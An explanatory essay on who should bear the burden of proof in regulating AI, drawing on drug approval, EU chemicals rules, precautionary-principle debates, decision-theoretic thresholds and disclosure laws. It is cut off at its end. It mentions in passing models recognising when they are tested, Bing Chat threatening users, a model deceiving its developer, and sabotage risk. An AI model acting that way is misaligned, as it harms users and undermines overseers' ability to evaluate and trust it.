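Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If the FDA requires one trial, it approves 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones. Requiring a second trial would probably leave no more than one useless drug, but it would also reject 9 of the working ones. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, the FDA would approve 450 working drugs and only about 12 useless ones after a single trial. How much proof to require therefore depends on how likely the claim was to be true before testing.

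In February 2026 the FDA's leaders lowered the usual requirement for approving a drug from two pivotal trials to one with confirmatory evidence, which the law had allowed since 1997. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They argued that knowledge of how a drug acts in the body now provides assurance that once had to come from a second trial, and they estimated that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

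In June, the FDA issued draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), that asks for either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a related disease. The FDA also warns that one trial at the usual threshold may not be enough if the drug was unlikely to work. The company still has to prove that its drug works, but the law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the change could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

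### When a drug trial has no control group

If a disease is rare or fatal, it may be impossible or unethical to leave some patients untreated for comparison. The FDA can then accept an external control, a group of patients outside the trial. A historical control is an external control from an earlier period. But the two groups may differ in ways that affect their health and have nothing to do with the drug.

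The FDA's draft guidance gives six conditions under which comparing patients in a trial with patients outside it can support a drug. Doctors must know well how the disease develops without treatment. The outside patients must closely resemble those in the trial, receive similar other treatments and enter observation at a comparable point. The outcome must be objective, and researchers must define and measure it comparably in both groups. The estimated effect must be so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. For grave diseases without good treatments, the FDA may accept more uncertainty, because rejecting or delaying a drug that works is also harmful.

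AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, is a hard case. Its developer, uniQure, gave ten patients in a small American trial sham surgery as a control, but four switched to the real treatment after about a year (uniQure, 2026). The main evidence compares treated patients over three years with similar untreated people from an international registry. According to BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion around external controls*, the FDA agreed in 2024 that such a comparison could be the basis of an application, then changed its mind in late 2025 and asked for a new trial with sham surgery.

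In June 2026, after Makary and Prasad had left the agency, uniQure decided to apply after all. The evidence was still the three-year comparison, but the people judging it had changed. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) calls the decision another regulatory U-turn. The treatment then missed its main goal at four years, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). The FDA accepted the application for review in November and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. uniQure is preparing a trial of about 200 people, a third of whom will receive standard care, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

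In early 2026 the FDA ruled on two treatments for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease. It rejected REGENXBIO's gene therapy, partly because the patients from outside the trial used for comparison were too different from those in it. It approved Denali's enzyme treatment after levels of a key disease marker in patients' spinal fluid fell by 91%, a drop that was very unlikely without the drug. An AI developer with a result that clear would not need a control group either, but a regulator judging smaller effects would have nothing like a registry of untreated patients to use for comparison.

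### What the burden cost patients

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman attributed the fall to the 1962 law and concluded that patients had lost more from missing out on new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. The same year the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser, and found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Wardell called the American delay the "drug lag".

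The number of new drugs also fell in countries that had not passed the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. They estimated that the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, a serious increase but one that explains much less than the whole decline. Britain was an imperfect comparison because it tightened its own rules after thalidomide and many companies sold drugs in both countries.

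The law also had benefits that a count of new drugs leaves out. Congress made the FDA re-examine drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had completed action on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs, and some had presumably taken them instead of something that worked.

The lag in reviews later disappeared. From 1992 the FDA used fees from companies to hire reviewers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that, for drugs reviewed between 2001 and 2010, the FDA took a median of 303 days to complete its first review, against 366 in Europe and 352 in Canada. So a well-staffed regulator can be quick even when companies still have the burden of proof. But review is only the last stage of bringing a new drug to market, which Prasad and Makary estimate takes more than seven years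 on average. An AI approval process that took that long would in effect be a ban.

### REACH: "no data, no market"

The European Union applied a similar idea to chemicals in its REACH regulation, in force since June 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties and hazards. Larger amounts require more data, and from ten tonnes the company must also assess the risks. REACH also covered chemicals already on sale, with registration deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018. By the 2018 deadline, about 13,600 companies had registered some 21,500 substances. The EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 existing chemicals in almost thirty years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many European registrations rely on old studies or on data about similar substances.

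In 2018 German government scientists found that about a third of the REACH files they checked on the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the legal requirements, and many others needed a closer look. The original rules required the agency to check only 5% of files in detail, which the EU later raised to 20%. A company could therefore keep selling a chemical for years with poor data. The European Commission estimated that registration had cost companies about €2.5 billion by the second deadline. The benefits are much harder to measure because nobody can count the illnesses that REACH prevented.

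Despite its slogan, REACH does not generally require companies to prove that chemicals are safe. The agency checks that a registration is complete but does not approve the substance, so registration imposes only a burden of production. To restrict a substance across the EU, the authorities have to show an unacceptable risk, which can take years. In January 2023 five countries proposed restricting PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals, and three years later the agency's committees were still working on the proposal.

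The EU shifts the burden of persuasion to companies only for certain very hazardous substances on a special list, such as some carcinogens. To keep using one, a company must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Even the EU, which put precaution into its treaties, reserves strong precaution for substances already known to be hazardous.

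### Does the demand for proof amount to a ban?

Critics say that nobody knows what proof of safety for an advanced AI system would look like, so demanding it amounts to banning such systems. Testing alone could not establish risks as small as those in *Affirmative safety*. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a model fails dangerously in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses. If p is the failure rate and the developer sees no failures in n tests, it needs:

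(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that an AI system fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 tests without a single failure. The tests must also resemble real use, and Wasil and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Nuclear engineers can estimate that a reactor core will suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years without waiting that long, because they know how often pumps and valves fail and can combine the figures. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

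Supporters of this view reply that they want evidence, not certainty. No company has ever proved a drug safe beyond doubt, and the FDA asks only for evidence from which experts could fairly draw a conclusion. The standard can also rise with the danger. The developer of a less capable model could meet it by showing that the model gives no useful help with weapons. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4, arguing that the risk of sabotage by the model was very low but not negligible. A regulator might find that argument weak but could at least examine it.

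This reply is right about what the burden means, but its comparison with drugs is incomplete. The FDA can settle for less than certainty because researchers broadly agree on what a good drug trial is. Without an agreed method, an AI regulator might reject everything, or it might accept whatever paperwork companies send. Inadequate safety cases have been accepted before. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

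Some supporters accept that the rule would stop the most advanced systems for now. They see the lack of good evidence that a system is safe as a reason not to build it, and some bills and public statements propose halting development on these grounds. Whether the halt would end depends on how developers can learn about the dangers. A drug company learns a lot from a few dozen closely watched volunteers before the public takes any risk. If small, supervised trials can reveal most of what is dangerous about an AI system, the demand for evidence would delay AI rather than stop it. But if some dangers appear only when millions of people use a system, no evidence gathered beforehand would be enough, and the critics would be right to call the rule a ban.

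### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because restricting a technology carries risks and so does permitting it. For example, blocking an AI system might prevent a cyberattack but delay a cancer treatment. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they notice only some of the risks. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, the psychological reasons are that people mind losses more than they value gains and tend to trust natural things over new technology.

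Sunstein's objection is weaker against a burden of proof than against a general rule to avoid risk. A burden of proof does not forbid every option, since it only settles what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. The FDA has worked under one for decades and considers the harm of delay when it decides how much evidence to ask for, so Sunstein is wrong that precaution must lead to paralysis. But a regulator can still neglect that harm, as the drug-lag studies suggest the FDA did in the 1960s, and Sunstein is right that precaution can hide some of the people it harms.

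Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), tries to state the principle so that it does not contradict itself. Anyone who invokes it must specify how bad the harm must be and how strong the evidence for it, and must apply the same thresholds to the precaution. Suppose the threshold is a plausible way for something to cause a catastrophe. If an AI system meets it and a two-year delay does not, the principle supports the delay. If the delay could plausibly cause a catastrophe too, for instance by giving a hostile state a decisive military lead, that threshold cannot justify the delay, and one has to try another, perhaps by demanding stronger evidence of both dangers. Steel also asks for the least costly of the precautions that pass. Applying the same thresholds to the AI system and the precaution removes the contradiction, but people can still disagree about which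 dangers are plausible.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to situations that meet the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes wild speculation.

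People worried about an AI catastrophe can make a good case that probabilities are unreliable and that the worst outcome is unacceptable. It is much harder to claim that the gains matter little, since many people hope AI will cure diseases. The claim is more plausible if caution only delays the gains, though people who are ill now could reasonably object. The cautious option must also guarantee a tolerable minimum, and a restriction in one country cannot do that if another country builds the same system anyway.

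## The view that neither side carries a standing burden

People who hold the third view do not want to settle in advance who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. They think a burden of proof is a rough summary of the harm from two errors, restricting AI wrongly and permitting it wrongly, and that a government should estimate those harms directly in each case. It might then require a cheap safety test on little evidence, but demand much stronger evidence before halting AI development altogether.

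### Burdens of proof as hidden costs

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow imagines doctors choosing treatments the way courts decide cases. A sensible doctor considers how likely the disease is, how much an operation helps people who have it and how much it harms people who do not. That doctor would not follow a rule of operating whenever a patient is more than 50% likely to have the disease, or a rule that leaving ten sick patients untreated is better than operating on one healthy person. Kaplow thinks the law should set its standards of proof with the same attention to consequences. The usual defence of the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases, which sets the threshold at 50%, assumes that mistaken wins for either side are equally bad.

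The medical comparison fits rules that allow or forbid future conduct, such as driving licences, permits for nuclear plants and approval of mergers. Most proposed restrictions on AI are of this kind. In Kaplow's analysis, the strength of evidence needed to forbid something depends partly on how common harmful cases are and how strongly the evidence points to harm. It also depends on how much society gains by stopping a harmful activity compared with what it loses by stopping a harmless one. The ordinary standards of proof leave out this comparison. For example, an examiner should be much surer that someone drives safely before licensing them to drive a truck full of hazardous chemicals than before licensing them to drive a car. Kaplow calls the default "immaterial" here, because it decides only the cases in which the expected benefit and harm of a ban are exactly equal.

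The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argue in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (2007) that a court has to reach a decision, but people discussing a question often want only to become more or less confident of an answer. It may then not matter whether their confidence passes any particular threshold. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that the law's long experience with burdens of proof is still useful for analysing everyday arguments, though the two settings differ. AI policy involves both decisions and discussion. A government has to decide whether a chip needs an export licence, whereas a researcher can conclude that export controls probably slowed Chinese laboratories a little without having to decide what to do about them.

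A more practical complaint is that "the burden is on you" tends to end a discussion, because it leaves the speaker with nothing further to do. It also usually rests on an unstated assumption about what to compare AI with. People who want a pause seem to owe an argument if AI is like most new technologies, which did more good than harm, but developers seem to owe one if it is more like an untested drug. Someone who says instead "I think a disaster is about 2% likely, because earlier technologies rarely caused one" has given a reason that others can dispute. An opponent may start from 20%, and the two may never agree, but each can see what the other is assuming.

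### The threshold

A simple version of the calculation needs four quantities. H is the size of the harm if it happens, and p is the probability that it happens without a restriction. The restriction prevents a share e of the harm and costs K, which includes any benefits of AI that people lose because of it. Without the restriction, the expected loss is:

p × H

With the restriction, it is:

p × (1 − e) × H + K

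The restriction is worth having if the second figure is smaller, which is true when p × e × H > K. So a government should restrict when the probability of harm is above:

p* = K / (e × H)

If a restriction costs 5 units and prevents 10% of a 100-unit harm, the threshold probability p* is 5/10, or 50%. If it prevents 80%, p* is 5/80, or 6.25%. Someone who thinks the harm is 20% likely should oppose the restriction in the first case and support it in the second. If the restriction prevents less than 5% of the harm, it is not worth having even when the harm is certain. Because the formula multiplies p by e, halving the estimate of how well a policy works has the same effect as halving the estimated probability of harm.

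This threshold depends on how much is lost from each error. If the harm was never going to happen, a wrong restriction wastes K, which is 5 units. If the harm was going to happen, a wrong permission loses e × H − K, which is 5 units when the restriction prevents 10% of the harm and 75 when it prevents 80%. The threshold equals the loss from a wrong restriction divided by the sum of the two losses, so it is 5/(5 + 5), or 50%, in the first case and 5/(5 + 75), or about 6%, in the second. "More likely than not" is the right standard when the two losses are equal. Requiring 95% certainty before restricting implies that a wrong restriction is 19 times as bad as a wrong permission.

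The same arithmetic shows what the other views assume about the relative size of the losses. *Affirmative safety* suggested a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 on the risk of biological weapons made with AI's help. Even if banning the system removed the risk entirely, this calculation would support that ceiling only if the harm were 100,000 times as bad as the loss from the ban. Many people would accept that ratio for an engineered pandemic, but they should then defend it as a claim about how the two losses compare. Narayanan and Kapoor's sliding scale is close to this view, since a more intrusive measure has a larger K. The formula also lowers the probability needed to justify a measure when the possible harm is larger, but they resist this for speculative risks because they distrust the probabilities.

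People who are unsure how well a restriction works can use the average value of e. If e is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8, the average is 0.45 and p* is about 11%. Using the average is correct only if the restriction works equally well whether or not the danger is real. A ban on a model may work worst against the most dangerous users, because they try hardest to get around it. In that case, the average overstates what the ban achieves.

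The two readers of Kimi K3 disagree about e. If the chip controls did not slow Chinese AI, then e is zero or negative, and the controls are not worthwhile for that purpose, however great the danger is estimated to be.

The formula leaves out how people behave before the decision. A developer who expects to need a regulator's permission may collect better safety evidence, or drop a useful project because the regulator's decision is too uncertain. Kaplow would count these effects among the benefits and harms. They are also a reason to have a fixed burden, since developers can prepare for a rule they know in advance.

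Another reason is distrust of whoever does the weighing. Kaplow grants that a very demanding standard may be best when a government might use the law against its political opponents. But those cases are hard to identify, and applying the standard to every case has drawbacks of its own. A government that sets K and H afresh for each AI company could also end up with figures that favour the companies it likes.

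### The reversal test

Even an honest government may misjudge the costs because it is used to the present arrangement. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the way things are. Among other evidence, they cite a survey in which electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some of the customers had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred what they had, and so did about 58% of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

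The test is for someone who thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too, Bostrom and Ord put the onus on them to explain "why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". Only a few of the values a quantity could have are better than the values on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Someone who opposes both tightening and loosening the limit on the chips that China may buy would have to explain why neither change would improve on the current limit.

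A defender of the status quo can have good answers to the test. One is that change itself is expensive, so the United States may be right not to switch to the metric system even though few people doubt that it is better. Another is that the possible gains from a change are small and the possible losses very large. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less informative about large changes, so it suits an adjustment to a licensing limit better than a halt to AI development.

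They have a second test for people who object that change itself does harm. Suppose a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this, which suggests that the original level of intelligence was not ideal.

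A similar story can test the claim that slowing AI would be bad only because of the disruption. Suppose a fire at a chip factory slows AI progress for two years, companies adjust, and the factory is about to reopen. Anyone who objected only to the disruption should now be willing to keep the slower pace. If they are not, they have some other reason for wanting AI to go faster.

The reversal test weakens Justice O'Connor's reason for putting the burden on whoever wants change, because there is less reason to protect the present state of affairs if it is largely an accident. Bostrom and Ord still place a burden of proof on people who defend the status quo against change in both directions. Failing the test gives grounds to suspect bias but does not show that the status quo is wrong.

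### When it pays to wait

A government can also put off the decision until it knows more. In the earlier example, a restriction that costs 5 units prevents 80% of a harm of 100 units. If the probability of harm is 10%, restricting now has an expected loss of 7 units, which is the cost of 5 plus a 10% chance of the remaining 20 units of harm. Never restricting has an expected loss of 10 units.

Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. A government that waits for the result would restrict only if the danger is real, and would then lose 25 units. The chance of that is 10%, so its expected loss is 2.5 units. The research is worth up to 4.5 units, the difference between 7 and 2.5.

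This assumes that no harm happens during the year. If more than about 56% of the preventable harm from a real danger would come before the research is finished, restricting at once is better. The case for waiting is also weaker when the losses are irreversible. If no plausible result would bring the probability below 6.25%, the research cannot change the decision, and the government should restrict without waiting. Research on the danger also provides little information about e, which may be the more uncertain number.

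A government can sometimes learn about a policy's effects while applying it. The economist Charles Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), describes a method he calls adaptive diversification, in which an authority randomly gives some people one treatment and the rest another, compares the results, and changes the shares for the next group. Manski and a colleague suggested it for testing and treating tuberculosis in public clinics. An AI regulator could try something similar with safeguards on a hosted model by applying a strict filter to some accounts and a looser one to others. It could not do so with a worldwide release of model weights or a national pause.

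### When nobody can defend the numbers

The main objection to this view is that the formula needs values for p and e, and nobody can defend any for the most serious AI risks, so the result only reflects the values its user chose. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper counts only the interests of people already alive and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. *The standard case for delaying AI* sets out the common argument for the opposite conclusion, that reducing the risk of human extinction outweighs any harm that delay does to people alive today. Two people could agree on p and e and still disagree about a pause because they count different people in H and K.

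Small technical assumptions can matter as much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 24-month pause that both leading rivals observe. The remaining probability of a global catastrophe is 6.7% if a "takeoff", a period of very fast AI progress, would last 18 months at full speed, and 26.1% if it would last 36. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a version of a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing. In the model of open-weight release in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), each of four policies is best under some assumptions. Such models help people see which assumptions matter most, but someone who wants a particular answer can still choose the inputs that produce it.

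Some rule must still apply in the meantime. An AI chip, for example, either needs an export licence this year or it does not. Kaplow's remark that the default is immaterial depends on somebody having a usable estimate of the benefits and costs. If nobody has one, the default decides most cases.

Supporters can answer that a government that refuses to estimate these quantities still acts on an assumption about them. If it permits a model because nobody has proved the model dangerous, it acts as though p × e × H is smaller than K. If it keeps a ban because nobody has proved the ban useless, it acts as though p × e × H is larger. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a fixed burden is neutral, but it does not help the government find the right numbers.

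Manski argues that analysts should stop pretending to have exact numbers. In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011), he criticised analysts who express certainty about the effects of policies when their predictions depend on unsupported assumptions. In one common pattern, "dueling certitudes", two analysts confidently make contradictory predictions because they started from different assumptions. The confident readings of Kimi K3 come close to this pattern.

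Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects to the way medical researchers favour existing treatments. They design standard trials to allow a 5% chance of accepting a new treatment that is no better than the old one and a 10% to 20% chance of rejecting one that is better, without considering how much patients lose from each error. This in effect puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. Manski would prefer analysts to report the range of effects that the data and believable assumptions allow, and to choose a policy based on that range.

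Two rules let a government choose a policy without assigning a probability to each value in the range. Under maximin, the rule behind Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle, it picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, it picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice would have.

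Take the same harm of 100 units and restriction costing 5. Suppose experts can agree only that the probability of harm is between 0 and 20%, and that the restriction would prevent between 10% and 80% of the harm. The extreme cases are enough to apply both rules:

| Case | Expected loss if permitted | Expected loss if restricted | Regret from permitting | Regret from restricting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
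| No danger | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% danger, restriction prevents 10% | 20 | 23 | 0 | 3 |
| 20% danger, restriction prevents 80% | 20 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Largest figure | 20 | 23 | 11 | 5 |

Maximin favours permission, because the worst expected loss is 20 units with permission and 23 with the restriction. Minimax regret favours the restriction, because the largest regret is 5 units with the restriction and 11 with permission. So the two rules lead to different policies even though everyone accepts the same facts.

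Maximin favours permission here, despite its reputation for caution, because in the worst case for a restriction the harm happens and the restriction hardly works. It would favour restriction if supporters could show that the restriction would prevent more than a quarter of the harm. Minimax regret would favour permission if opponents could show that the danger is below 12.5%.

Using maximin to avoid a standing burden of proof can also end up placing one on whoever wants change. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a government knows how well off people are now and learns from a vote how many would prefer a new policy, but it doesn't know how much better or worse off the policy would make them. Under maximin, the government always keeps the status quo, "regardless of the empirical evidence", because the new policy could always turn out worse.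 Under minimax regret, it may choose either, depending on the vote.

If a policy can be applied to only some cases, the minimax-regret choice is usually to split it that way. In the example, Manski's formula would restrict 11/(11 + 5), or about 69%, of cases, which cuts the largest regret from 5 units to about 3.4. This could work for export licences to many similar buyers, though the buyers would object to unequal treatment. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, even if the results differ.

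These rules replace the dispute about exact values with one about the ends of a range. This helps when people who disagree about the most likely value can agree on which values are possible, but for catastrophic AI risk they may not agree even on that. If nobody can rule out a 100% chance of harm, both rules favour the restriction in the example, so persuading the government to widen the range is almost enough to secure the restriction. The range includes only possibilities that somebody has thought of, and Manski accepts that a policy chosen in this way is at best "reasonable", not optimal.

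If officials cannot agree on a range either, they still need a default, which can vary by restriction. A government could keep a cheap safeguard that has worked elsewhere unless a company shows that it fails, and let an expensive, untested one lapse unless its supporters show that it works.

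## The view that whoever holds the evidence must produce it

Some people would ask why the evidence is weak and who could supply more of it before falling back on a default. For AI, that is very often the developer, which trained the model, tested it and can see how customers use it. On this view, the developer should have the burden of production, regardless of who has the burden of persuasion. Likewise, the government should produce the evidence when it is the one holding it.

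This view is easy to combine with the others. Bommasani's group, for example, wants strong evidence before any heavy regulation but still favours transparency requirements. The view doesn't replace the others, though, because somebody must still lose if the matter remains unclear after all the evidence has been produced.

### Rules about conduct and rules about records

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may be a good reason to delay banning it, but it is a poor reason to delay the label, which helps people find out. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding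 of AI can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to delay substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to hurry process rules that make developers document their systems. Such rules are evidence-seeking, meaning that they require somebody to produce or disclose information without forbidding the activity.

The argument assumes that the evidence will not become available on its own. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the behaviour but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the choices that led to it. Much AI research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. A good safety record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986.

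The distinction between substantive and process rules also matters for Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a model's cost and the computation used to train it are poor guides to its danger. Casper and colleagues agree that these measures are imperfect and that a substantive rule requires carefully weighing costs and benefits. They reply that if a process rule sets its threshold in the wrong place, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, a drawback they call "practically negligible".

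That conclusion is too hasty, because documentation is worth requiring only if it is likely enough to produce useful information. In the earlier example, research that showed for certain whether a danger was real was worth up to 4.5 units. On the same assumptions, a documentation rule with a one in three chance of settling the question would be worth 1.5 units, which would justify a cost of 1 unit. With a one in ten chance, the rule would be worth less than half a unit, which would not.

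### Fifteen objectives and seven jurisdictions

Casper and colleagues list fifteen objectives for evidence-seeking regulation. The first is a government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems. Under the next nine, which concern documentation, developers would register their most advanced systems, describe what each is for, and report both their own risk assessment and an outside assessor's. They would also document their plans for reducing risks, their monitoring after release, their security, their computing power and their procedures for shutting a system down. Under two more, authorities would see these documents in full and the public would see them with redactions, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

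They then checked how many of the fifteen were in place in seven jurisdictions. The counts are a snapshot of February 2025:

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed, in whole or part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
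| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had met only one objective, which was to have a government institute. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of the Commerce Department. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents.

The American row has changed most since then because states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if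 lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires similar documents and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break them. Developers of the most powerful models must notify the Commission, test the models and report serious incidents. They must also reduce the risks they find, which goes further than disclosure. A code of practice sets deadlines for incident reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Most leading American developers signed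 the code, but Meta refused. Developers send their full risk reports to the Commission, whereas California relies more on publication.

California's list of reportable incidents is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer does not have to report that outsiders have found a way around a model's safeguards if nobody has been hurt. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 could also be raised against this law's computing threshold.

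### Objections

The obvious objection is cost. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to even the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. This reply is weaker for small developers, though a revenue threshold like California's largely exempts them. But if the leading companies already do the work, the law will produce little new evidence from them. It can still add a penalty for false statements and require documents from companies that never volunteered any.

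Another objection is that disclosure leads to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that if lawmakers then restrict AI, it will be because the information persuaded them, and that a democratic society should not need protection from such information. This reply is sound when officials see a fair sample of the evidence and have time to weigh it, but weaker if a single alarming report can lead to a ban within days.

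Companies may also avoid investigating risks, because a disclosure rule can reward ignorance, as the old American chemicals law did. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later hurt them in court. They propose requiring companies to assess risks as well as disclose them, so that no company can gain by skipping the assessment, and bringing in outside assessors. They expect developers to compete on safety practices once courts and the public can compare records. Europe's experience with chemicals suggests that somebody must also check the files companies submit.

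### When only compliant companies would take part

A regulator could also try to make hiding a bad AI system unprofitable. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible. In its model, the company knows how good its system is, while the regulator sees only the system's results on a limited test, which depend partly on luck. The company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence lets it earn an amount that depends on the test results, up to a cap.

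In one of their experiments the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. Suppose a licence with these figures lets a company earn 250 if its system passes and nothing if it fails. If a system that breaks the rules has at most a 6% chance of passing, its owner can expect to earn at most 0.06 × 250 = 15, no more than the fee, so it has no reason to enter. The owner of a good system with a 50% chance of passing can expect to earn 125. The regulator never has to prove that a particular system is bad, because the test starts from the assumption that it is. So the company has the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production.

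Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme can admit every compliant company and deter all the others only under a condition on the rule. Any random mixture of systems that break the rule must also break it. (There is a further technical requirement about borderline cases.)

Suppose a rule requires a system to be right more than 65% of the time for each of two groups of people. System A is right 90% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second, and system B is the reverse, so both break the rule. A company that sends each request to A or B with equal probability is right 70% of the time for both groups and complies, although it has improved neither system. In the model, the company's expected earnings from any licence are the average of what it would earn with A alone and with B alone. If that average is above the fee, at least one of the two bad systems is profitable too. The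 regulator must therefore either let in a bad system or keep out the compliant mixture.

Checklists are often flawed because a company may be able to pass by mixing systems that each fail a different item, even though failing any one item breaks the rule. Singh and colleagues simulated a regulator that prohibited three patterns of test results and checked for each separately. It licensed a service that mixed all three equally, but a regulator that also prohibited every mixture of the three did not.

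Prohibiting the mixtures is the cautious remedy, but some compliant companies then stay out. Another remedy is to change the rule. If the rule sets a minimum for average accuracy across the groups, no mixture of failing systems can pass, but a system that serves one group badly might.

The scheme gives companies a reason to test their systems, since a company that has not done so risks the fee. It works less well on a company that wrongly believes its system is good. The experiments used image recognition and a simulated fairness rule, where a regulator can draw many samples of ordinary behaviour, but a rare catastrophe would not show up in such samples.

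### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government cut off two AI models on evidence it did not make public. On 2 June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

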